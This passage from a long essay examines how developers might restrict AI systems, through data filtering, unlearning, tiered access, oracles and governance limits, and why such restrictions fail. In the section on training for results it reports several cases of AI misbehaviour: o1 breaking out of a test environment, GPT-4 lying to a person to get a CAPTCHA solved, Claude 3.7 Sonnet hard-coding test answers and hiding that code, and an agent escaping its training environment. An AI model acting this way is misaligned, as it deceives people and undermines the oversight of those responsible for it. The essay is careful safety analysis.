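Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during the original training. They removed medical text from the ordinary training data and periodically adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. In a model with one billion weights, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression can also make the model lose some of its other knowledge, though this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

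Most unlearning methods require a collection of examples to forget, and nobody can collect every kind of harmful request. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), the developer instead specifies what the model should keep, and the model forgets everything else. This could suit one of Drexler's limited services, such as a translator, but the result would no longer be a general model.

### Working out what nobody taught

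Removing knowledge from a model achieves little if the model can work it out again. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI*, a note last updated in 2017, argues that good limits on a general AI are harder to design than they look, partly because the system can often derive particular abilities from more general ones. A general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so engineers can't simply make it better at one than the other.

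Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer removes everything about chess openings from the training data but leaves in the rules. The model can still compare first moves by counting the options each one creates. Moving the king's pawn two squares frees White's queen and a bishop, and usually gives White about 30 possible moves next turn, compared with about 19 after moving the pawn on the left edge one square. A model that chooses moves that create more options could therefore arrive at one of the most popular openings in chess without any training data about it.

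The model would need more time than a player who had memorised the openings. It could never work out which of Black's replies is called the Sicilian Defence, because the name doesn't follow from the rules.

The same distinction probably applies to dangerous knowledge. A capable model may be able to reconstruct a fact that follows from general principles, but reasoning alone may not be enough to recover one that people learned only by experiment. This would make filtering more promising for much of biology than for computer security, where a flaw in a program follows from code that the model can read.

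Experience with Anthropic's models supports this view of computer security. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to attack software, but in one series of tests it took full control of ten fully patched programs. Two earlier models had not come close to this. Anthropic attributes the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic also tried to "differentially reduce" these abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, ITPro reports. It then left cyber-focused training out of Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 still found software flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it turned them into working attacks in only four cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Leaving out the training may have limited the more specialised skill of building attacks, though Mythos 5 was also a stronger model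 in other ways.

The gap soon narrowed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card.

Withholding special training is milder than filtering, so these results do not show what would happen if a developer removed every text about computer security. But to stop a model from finding flaws in code, the developer might also have to remove its ability to program, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

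The filtering experiments can't settle the question, because their models were too small to work out much for themselves. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend towards more effective filtering might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter missed.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user can also give a model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but left their reading comprehension intact.

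Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped, because they then failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text containing the answer.

If a model can search the web, it may find the missing document by itself, so a developer who relies on removal also has to consider what the model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues reply that when information is that easy to find, people could search for it themselves, so the model probably adds little. This is reasonable for a simple fact in an abstract, but less so for a technical paper that the user needs help to understand.

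They also suggest a way to use this weakness. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter out knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, put it in a separate database, and connect the model to that database only for trusted users.

### What experts agreed in Singapore

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, contributed to the resulting statement. They describe filtering as an effective way to limit dangerous knowledge, and as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model whose weights anyone can download. They estimate that models with downloadable weights are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

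Experiments with filtering are expensive, slow and prone to error, and researchers do not yet understand which abilities it works for. Unlearning can make models safer, but it also prevents some beneficial uses of the removed knowledge. The best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

Both methods require developers to decide what to remove, which is difficult because some laboratory protocols are useful for both harmless and harmful experiments, and people can split some harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent. The contributors still think competing companies could share filters, because no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its training data.

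The statement shows that these views have broad support, but it does not independently confirm the experiments. Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, also co-led the work on *Deep Ignorance*.

### One model, two levels of access

A developer can instead leave the dangerous abilities in the model and restrict who may use them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working on beneficial applications in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

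Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check every request. In August 2026, Anthropic described how they worked for biology in the earlier Fable 5. When a classifier detected a restricted request, the software sent it to Opus 5, which was less capable in biology and so less useful to someone with bad intentions. When Anthropic launched this arrangement in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average.

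Fable's users lose very little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Biologists lose much more, because the classifiers redirect a large fraction of requests about subjects such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic therefore does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

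If Anthropic had filtered those subjects out of the training data, the vetted scientists who use Mythos would have lost them too. Restricted release lets the company give different users different levels of access and change those levels later. But the abilities remain in the weights, so a thief who copied the weights would have the full model without Anthropic's classifiers. For the same reason, this approach can't protect a model that anyone can download. In Lee and colleagues' terms for safety cases, Fable's limits are control-based, while the limits of a successfully filtered model would be intrinsic.

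Rathi and Radford suggest combining the two approaches, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Instead of training both from scratch, the developer could train the filtered model first and then teach a copy the missing subjects. They expect this extra training to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Anyone who stole the public model would get one without the dangerous knowledge, but the developer would still have to protect the full model's weights.

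## Why might a restriction on functions fail to hold?

A function restriction leaves a model's abilities in place, so it works only as long as nobody finds another way to use them. Users can combine outputs that the developer permits. Builders can write a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and can turn its outputs into actions. The system may also find a permitted action with the same effect as a forbidden one. None of these workarounds requires retraining the model, whereas restoring a removed capability usually does.

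### Writing with a system that only selects

Suppose a general AI system may answer only "yes" or "no", and a user wants it to write a letter. The user can ask whether the best first word comes in the first half of the dictionary, then keep halving the range. If the dictionary has 100,000 words, 17 questions are enough to find one word. To get the next word, the user starts again and includes the words found so far in the question. A 500-word letter takes 8,500 questions. Few people would have the patience, but a program that asked ten questions a second would finish in about 14 minutes.

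Limiting the system to probabilities doesn't prevent this either, because language models already write by giving probabilities. To produce a chatbot's reply, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, and ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A system that can only copy existing text can still write new text if the pieces it copies are short enough. *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a text generator that repeatedly searches a collection of existing text for a word or phrase to follow what it has written so far, then pastes it in. On a standard test, its text scored higher than that of ordinary language models in both automatic and human evaluations. Giving it a larger collection improved its text further, without more training.

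A system can evidently compose new sentences even if it selects every piece of them from a collection. Lan and colleagues trained their system to do this, so an ordinary search engine would not write nearly as well. An operator can make composing new sentences much harder by having the system return only whole documents instead of phrases.

The operator can also limit the number of answers. At 20 yes-or-no questions a day, the letter would take more than a year. Without such a limit, restricting each answer does little to restrict the total information. For the same reason, two oracles with safe 5-bit answers can together produce a dangerous 10-bit one. However, the limit also restricts people who have good reasons to ask more than 20 questions a day.

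### How text predictors became agents

In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through a "text in, text out" interface. The model could only continue a piece of text. OpenAI's safeguards mostly restricted who could use it and for what. The company approved customers, reviewed each application before launch and asked how open-ended it was. It listed ways to make applications safer, such as keeping a person in the loop and limiting the length of inputs and outputs. OpenAI also argued that it could change people's access later if the model stayed on its own servers, but not if they could download it.

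Restricting GPT-3 to producing text did not keep it from being used to operate computers, because computers accept commands as text. *OpenAI natural language shell example*, by the programmer dpoulopoulos, connects GPT-3 to a computer with a program that fits on a page. The program shows GPT-3 six requests in plain English, such as counting the files in a folder, each with the matching command. When the user types a new request, GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a command, and the program runs it if the user confirms. GPT-3 still only predicts text, but the commands it writes can delete files. The confirmation is a single step in the program, and any programmer could remove it.

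OpenAI's own researchers soon trained GPT-3 to use the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave it a text-only browser that let it search Bing and follow existing links, but not fill in forms. They explained that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model ever stumbled on it.

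Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from their system to be very low, because its actions were so limited and it seemed far too weak to get around the limits. They added that the burden of proof for giving a model web access, even during training, should rise with the model's capabilities.

Later scaffolds left more of the decisions to the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes AutoGPT, which takes a general goal from the user and has a language model repeatedly write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. The people who write such a scaffold need not have trained the model, and a company that deploys a system may let users make it more like an agent.

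Developers then began to train models for this work. *BrowserAgent* (2025) trained a model to scroll, click and type on live web pages, with a memory for its main conclusions as it worked. After such training, the agency is partly in the model's weights and no longer only in the scaffold. Companies had strong commercial reasons to keep training models this way.

### Limits that exist only in the interface

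This history shows that limiting the form of a model's output does not limit what other software does with that output. OpenAI permitted text, which other software could use to do almost anything a computer can do.

A narrower output might not have prevented this. *BrowserAgent* chooses its actions from a predefined set. A builder could similarly write a list of 32 commands, use a ranking system to find the one that best suits a goal, run it, give the system a description of the result, and repeat. The combination is an agent, even though the ranking system only picks items from a short list, as a low-bandwidth oracle does.

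A restriction on functions can fail if builders can submit their own items for the model to rank, because they then decide what the choices mean and can use the rankings to build an agent. Building an agent is much harder if the developer permits only a search of its own vetted medical library, since the search returns only medical articles. The restriction can also fail if the developer loses control of the model, because a builder who can download the weights can ignore the official interface.

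Safety tests may not carry over from a restricted model to an agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers can't infer an agent's behavior from its language model's answers to questions. The agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs, interacts with its surroundings over many steps and may process information differently. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary. Still, a developer who has tested a model only by asking it questions has little basis for claiming that it will be safe when given a command line.

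### The nearest unblocked strategy

A restriction might fail because users and builders want to get around it, but a system might also get around it without anyone's help. Yudkowsky argues that if a system searches for the best way to reach a goal and its designers forbid the option it rates highest, it will choose the "nearest unblocked strategy", the next best option, which may be nearly the same thing.

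Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it considers inventing a new one. After further penalties it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then an advertising campaign persuading people to take it voluntarily. When the programmers forbid that too, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and everything seems fine. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

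Each penalty removes one option but leaves the AI's goal unchanged. Suppose 1,000 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, and the programmers think of and forbid 990 of them. The AI will still choose a harmful plan, the highest-scoring of the ten they missed.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must have a goal, or at least be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion. It must also have too many options for anyone to check them all. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, designers who forbid the centre square can check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it. Finally, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. A chess program's designers don't need an endless list of forbidden moves, because winning has an exact definition.

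A retriever trained once on a fixed set of queries and documents does not meet the first condition, because it has no goal. An oracle limited to 32 vetted answers may have a goal, but it does not have a wide choice of outputs. A news ranker trained to maximise clicks over ten weeks meets both conditions, even though it writes nothing. If the company bans angry political stories, the ranker may learn to keep users almost as absorbed with angry stories about local crime.

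Arbital recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. Its *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the reason with burritos. An AI that has seen one burrito poisoned with botulinum may not learn to avoid burritos poisoned with ricin, and an AI that has seen both may still accept a radioactive one. Showing it many good burritos and having it accept only burritos similar to those would be safer. Yudkowsky similarly argues that designers of limited systems should aim not to run a dangerous search at all, rather than run it and hope that it returns a safe answer.

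### Can a system learn the rule behind the prohibitions?

Armstrong, in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, suggests a reply. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one. They could keep adding colours, or the robot could learn from the first few prohibitions that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong asks whether an AI could generalise much further, and work out from being told not to vacuum the cat or use bleach on paintings that it must not imprison small children. It might instead learn to manipulate the people who issue the prohibitions.

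This reply looks stronger now that language models usually understand what a person means by a rule like the one about vases. But a system can understand a rule's purpose and still have been rewarded for getting around the rule.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a comment on Arbital's page, that nobody sensible would build an AI that maximises a stated goal minus a list of exceptions. He thought such an AI looked "totally doomed" for many other reasons, and expected developers to use designs without an explicit goal of that kind. Yudkowsky expected that advanced systems would still search a wide range of options for the best one.

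Christiano's objection rules out the simplest version of the story, but the pattern can occur in programs that are not superintelligent. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. After rule changes blocked some of its strategies, Eurisko found new ones close to them. The argument predicts this result, because Eurisko was searching for ways to win and had a huge number of options.

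### When the best plan is to build an agent

Karnofsky's tool AI would avoid the problem by only displaying plans. Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that this may not be enough, because the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the tool into an agent. The plan has to make good use of the owner's resources, such as money and energy. One of the most valuable is the tool itself, which can do more if it can act.

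The tool can reach this conclusion without any desire for freedom. Suppose a hospital asks it how to keep 200 epilepsy patients on the right dose using the least staff time. Having a doctor review each patient for ten minutes a week takes 33 hours a week. Having a programmer connect the tool to the prescription system, so that it can adjust the doses by itself, takes 80 hours once, and the hospital recovers that time in less than three weeks. A tool that compares plans by staff time will recommend the connection. Armstrong adds that the plan need not be openly described as creating an agent. The agent could be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

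One commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that making the tool stop after it suggests a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains.

Both are right about different tools. Google Maps considers only routes, so it cannot propose connecting itself to the steering wheel. A tool that can propose any plan could propose one that creates an agent. Its designers could limit it to certain kinds of plan, which is another function restriction, or people could refuse to carry out a plan that creates an agent, provided they recognise it as one. Armstrong was confident that he could construct a toy example in which the tool's best plan is to become an agent, but accepted that finding out how far this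 applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

Another commenter asked how to keep people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is closer to what happened after 2020, when programmers connected language models to command lines and browsers because it was useful, without a model having to suggest it.

### Does training for results bring agency back?

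*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this.

OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the exact values the tests expected instead of solving the general problem, and users reported that it hid this code in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this, but training rewards a model for cheating if nobody catches it.

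These examples are good evidence that training for results can produce methods nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that every capable system becomes an agent. All three models were working on tasks in which they could take steps towards a result, and their developers wanted them to be good at such tasks. A language model computes only when a user or a scaffold prompts it.

Bengio and colleagues give the best reply in their design for Scientist AI, which separates the part of the system that acts from the part that has to be honest. The scaffold can search and query databases, using rules that people can read and audit, but only to make the current answer more accurate. The predictor receives the results as information about the question, and it is still trained without regard to what its requests cause.

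Bengio and colleagues accept that the pressure towards agency returns if developers train the predictor on the results of its actions. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what that kind of training does, but disagree about whether a capable system needs it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also allows that a Scientist AI might acquire the properties of an agent by accident or through deliberate modification. The Scientist AI design protects against agency that arises in training, but does not stop a builder from writing a different scaffold with goals the builder chooses.

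### Small errors in a larger system

A restricted system can also become dangerous because something else relies on it. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, consider programs that answer questions in only one field, such as computer algebra systems, which solve equations and integrals for scientists. These programs make mistakes, even though they seem about as safe as an oracle could be.

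A typical system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This is right for every value of n except −1, where it divides by zero and the correct answer is ln x. Some systems also simplify an equation before solving it, which can create false solutions. For example, (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 simplifies to x − 1 = 0, which gives x = 1. But at x = 1 the original expression is 0/0, which is undefined, so the equation has no solution.

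A mathematician would probably notice either error. A larger AI system that calls the program thousands of times might base a design on a wrong answer, and the engineers might not find the cause until something broke. Sarma and Hay also worry that a superintelligent oracle could deliberately exploit such errors to give its users answers that look correct and are hard to check. They offer no example, and an oracle able to do this could probably mislead people in simpler ways. Accidental errors are a more convincing concern because they require only that people trust a component too much.

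To remedy this, they propose combining computer algebra with theorem provers such as Lean, which check every step. In one of their examples, the two together proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number from 5 upwards, which neither could do alone. The theorem prover organised the argument and the algebra system expanded (x + 1)⁵. But if the prover accepts that expansion without checking it, the proof is only as reliable as the algebra system. Rebuilding the algebra inside the prover would solve this, but existing algebra systems represent hundreds of years of work. It would take less work to mark every step that came from the algebra system, or to check it with a second system built independently.

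The same applies to a retrieval system that returns an outdated drug label. A doctor may notice the date, but if the label goes to an agent that writes prescriptions, perhaps no person will look at it. A safety case that covers only the retrieval system would leave out this risk.

### What the halting problem rules out

Restrictions can fail in many ways, and no program can reliably predict which AI systems will cause harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether it will ever cause harm.

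The proof relies on a 1936 result by Alan Turing. He showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Determining this is called the halting problem.

Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I, without any contact with the outside world.
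2. If T finishes, it does something that harms people.

The new program causes harm if T finishes on I and never does if T runs forever, so a perfect harm checker could determine whether T finishes. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Therefore, no perfect harm checker can exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no program could contain it with certainty, but accept that an imperfect checker might have a very low error rate. They note that engineers can prove the safety of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think such programs would be too limited for problems like epidemics and poverty.

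*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that the proof is about checking *every* program, which nobody needs to do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, although no method can predict all programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. This reply is correct, but it shows only that proving a particular system safe is possible in principle. It may still be far too difficult in practice.

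### Why a vetted list escapes the proof

A finite list of vetted outputs avoids the problem more simply, because nobody has to predict what the AI will do. Suppose reviewers have approved 32 answers. Software blocks any output that isn't on the list. If the AI runs for too long, the software stops it and returns a default answer. This works whatever program the AI runs, even though no general method could analyse it.

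Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, extend this idea beyond short lists. If a model always finishes and accepts only inputs up to a fixed length, somebody could in principle test every input. Nobody could do this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Melo and colleagues instead propose that a "judge" program check each output and that the software replace any rejected output with a harmless one. The difficulty is then writing a judge that correctly recognises harm, and the mathematics does not help with this. For 32 answers, people can do the judging themselves, provided they also consider which questions each answer might be given to, since a "yes" can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another.

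Melo and colleagues also show how a scaffold can undo the guarantee. If software keeps feeding a model's output back to it, a model that always finishes may become part of an agent that never does. The judge approved only the individual outputs, so its approval doesn't cover what the loop does with them. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again, but the person who writes the scaffold has to include it.

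A vetted list has the same weakness, so its designers would also have to limit how many answers a user or a scaffold can collect, or show that no sequence of answers could do harm.

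## Could developers and governments keep AI systems restricted?

A function restriction also fails if the developer drops it, perhaps because competitors are selling more useful agents. Restrictions would last only if governments imposed them on all developers or companies agreed on them.

### Two properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a legal limit based on an AI system's autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does cognitive work). Developers could build systems that rank high on any two of these, but should not build one that matches top human experts on all three until they can show that it is safe and controllable. Aguirre argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, so an AI that had it could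 replace them wholesale.

Aguirre would enforce the line partly through liability, which courts could apply sooner than a new regulator could write detailed rules.

| System | Property it lacks | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing rules for cars, with nothing added |
| Trustworthy personal assistant with limited abilities | High intelligence | Ordinary, fault-based |
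| Capable general system that only provides information | Autonomy | Ordinary, fault-based |
| System with all three properties | None | Strict, and in some cases criminal for individuals |

Under fault-based liability, victims generally have to show that the developer was careless, whereas strict liability makes even a careful developer pay for the harm, as it already does for companies that transport explosives or radioactive waste.

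Suppose an autonomous system has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and victims could prove carelessness in a quarter of such cases. The developer would pay an average of $50 million a year under fault-based liability and $200 million under strict liability. Under strict liability, leaving out autonomy would therefore make financial sense if autonomy brought in $100 million a year, but not if it brought in $1 billion.

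A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the worst disasters. Aguirre's additions would help here, because executives could face criminal charges and judges could order a company to stop work that clearly endangers the public.

### Keeping a capable system passive

A general AI system under a function restriction would qualify for the lower liability because it lacks autonomy. But Aguirre offers the lower liability only if autonomy is missing or "guaranteed to be manageable", and his account of general AI suggests why a developer would find that hard to guarantee.

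A chess program may play an unexpected move, but it will only ever play chess, whereas general systems can surprise their developers with the kinds of things they do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it acquired many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre thinks engineers could in principle build systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour, but current methods don't produce them.

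Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and a customer can make a system that only provides information more autonomous by building a scaffold around it. A court would then have to decide whether the customer or the developer had built the autonomous system. If the customer is liable, the developer has little reason to make the system hard to convert.

### What chips can enforce

Aguirre wants a firmer barrier against superintelligence, with legal caps on how much computation developers may use to train a model and how fast they may run it. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips used for AI. Governments could therefore check compliance through a handful of firms.

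OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Aguirre answers that governments would need to monitor large clusters of specialised chips, but not everyone who owns a computer.

The chips could do some of the enforcement. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. If a chip returned a signed reply within a thousandth of a second, it would have to be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or it could stop working after a certain number of operations unless a regulator renewed its licence.

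Aguirre accepts that a fixed cap would get weaker as methods improve. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If it fell as fast for the most capable systems, then after five years a developer could stay within the cap and build a system that would originally have needed about 98 times as much computation.

A more basic problem for function restriction is that a chip can count operations but can't detect whether they are ranking documents or writing commands. Licensed chips could therefore enforce a limit on how much computation goes into a system, but not a rule that the system must stay passive. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a company that broke such a rule, but only after someone discovered the breach by other means.

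The caps would also have to be international, because a developer could avoid a national ban by moving abroad. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide, in their own interests, not to build superintelligence. They could then agree on how to verify each other's compliance.

### Is an oracle an easier place to stop?

Byrnes, who proposed the self-unaware oracle, argued in 2019 that restricting AI to answering questions would make agreements easier to keep. Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* was a response to Gwern's argument that people will build agents anyway because agents are more useful.

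Byrnes pointed out that the same objection applies to every safe design. For example, an agent built to have little impact on the world will achieve less than one without that limit, so at some point people will have to agree not to build the most powerful system they can. Byrnes thought oracles were a good place to stop, because they could help people develop technology and make better decisions. People could also ask an oracle how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent.

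If developers stopped at oracles, which only answer questions, it would take more technical work to turn a permitted system into one of the most dangerous ones. A rogue employee might be able to make a company's well-behaved agent dangerous just by deleting the code that makes it ask for permission. An oracle would need more changes before it could act in the world by itself.

The rule would also be simple. An auditor might be able to verify that a general AI does nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". Verifying that an agent's impact on the world is low enough would be much harder, because somebody would first have to define "low enough".

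The spread of agents since 2023 weakens the argument about technical work. Language models that only wrote text were the closest anyone had come to building a general oracle, and programmers used short scaffolding programs to turn them into agents, though reliable agents took further training. According to Aguirre, major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent" by early that year.

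Byrnes had suspected the barrier was "probably not that high", and thought its height would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. The oracle in this argument would probably have had no internet connection, so it would have been harder for outsiders to convert than GPT-3 was.

The same history is weaker evidence against the simple rule, because companies never agreed to follow it. It shows what happens without an agreement, and Gwern had predicted that outcome. But the rule is less clear than it looks. Another program can read the pixels and act on them, so an auditor would have to check both the AI's output and what happens to it.

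A commenter argued that a government or company that has gained from each upgrade to its AI will insist that the next one is still within the rules, especially if a delay would benefit a competitor. Byrnes conceded that if this makes any agreement impossible, it doesn't matter which agreement would be easiest. He offered his whole argument with low confidence, and added in 2022 that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

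### A limit on how well a model predicts

By late 2026, the leading companies were publicly discussing common limits on how capable their models become. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should compare models by how well they predict.

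Perplexity measures this on text the model did not see in training. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 just before each one appeared. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

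Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. A lower loss is better, so a ceiling on ability sets a minimum loss. Pachocki would measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new "transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be.

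On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

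They gave an example of why they want common rules. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which its competitors would have shared under a common rule.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

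Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on a combined capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low a model's loss could go could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

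Kaplan also argues that a company could easily cheat by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

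Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

### How much would the limit slow progress?

Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out advances after pretraining, which OpenAI's own figures show can be large. The blogger TheZvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

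Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the effect from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if companies respond to a limit by concentrating on training it doesn't cover.

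*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat, which is to train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

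Even honest companies can get different figures for equally good predictions. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word has the same probability of 1/4, but the perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Companies could correct for this by measuring the loss per character on the same text.

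Larsen and colleagues also worry about discoveries that companies make but can't use while the limit applies. If the limit ended or a company broke it, progress could jump forward, and a thief could use the discoveries in the meantime. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would give more time and companies could add further limits later. They think existing models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers with only more training after pretraining, in which case a limit on perplexity would not be enough.

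### Why this is not a limit on function

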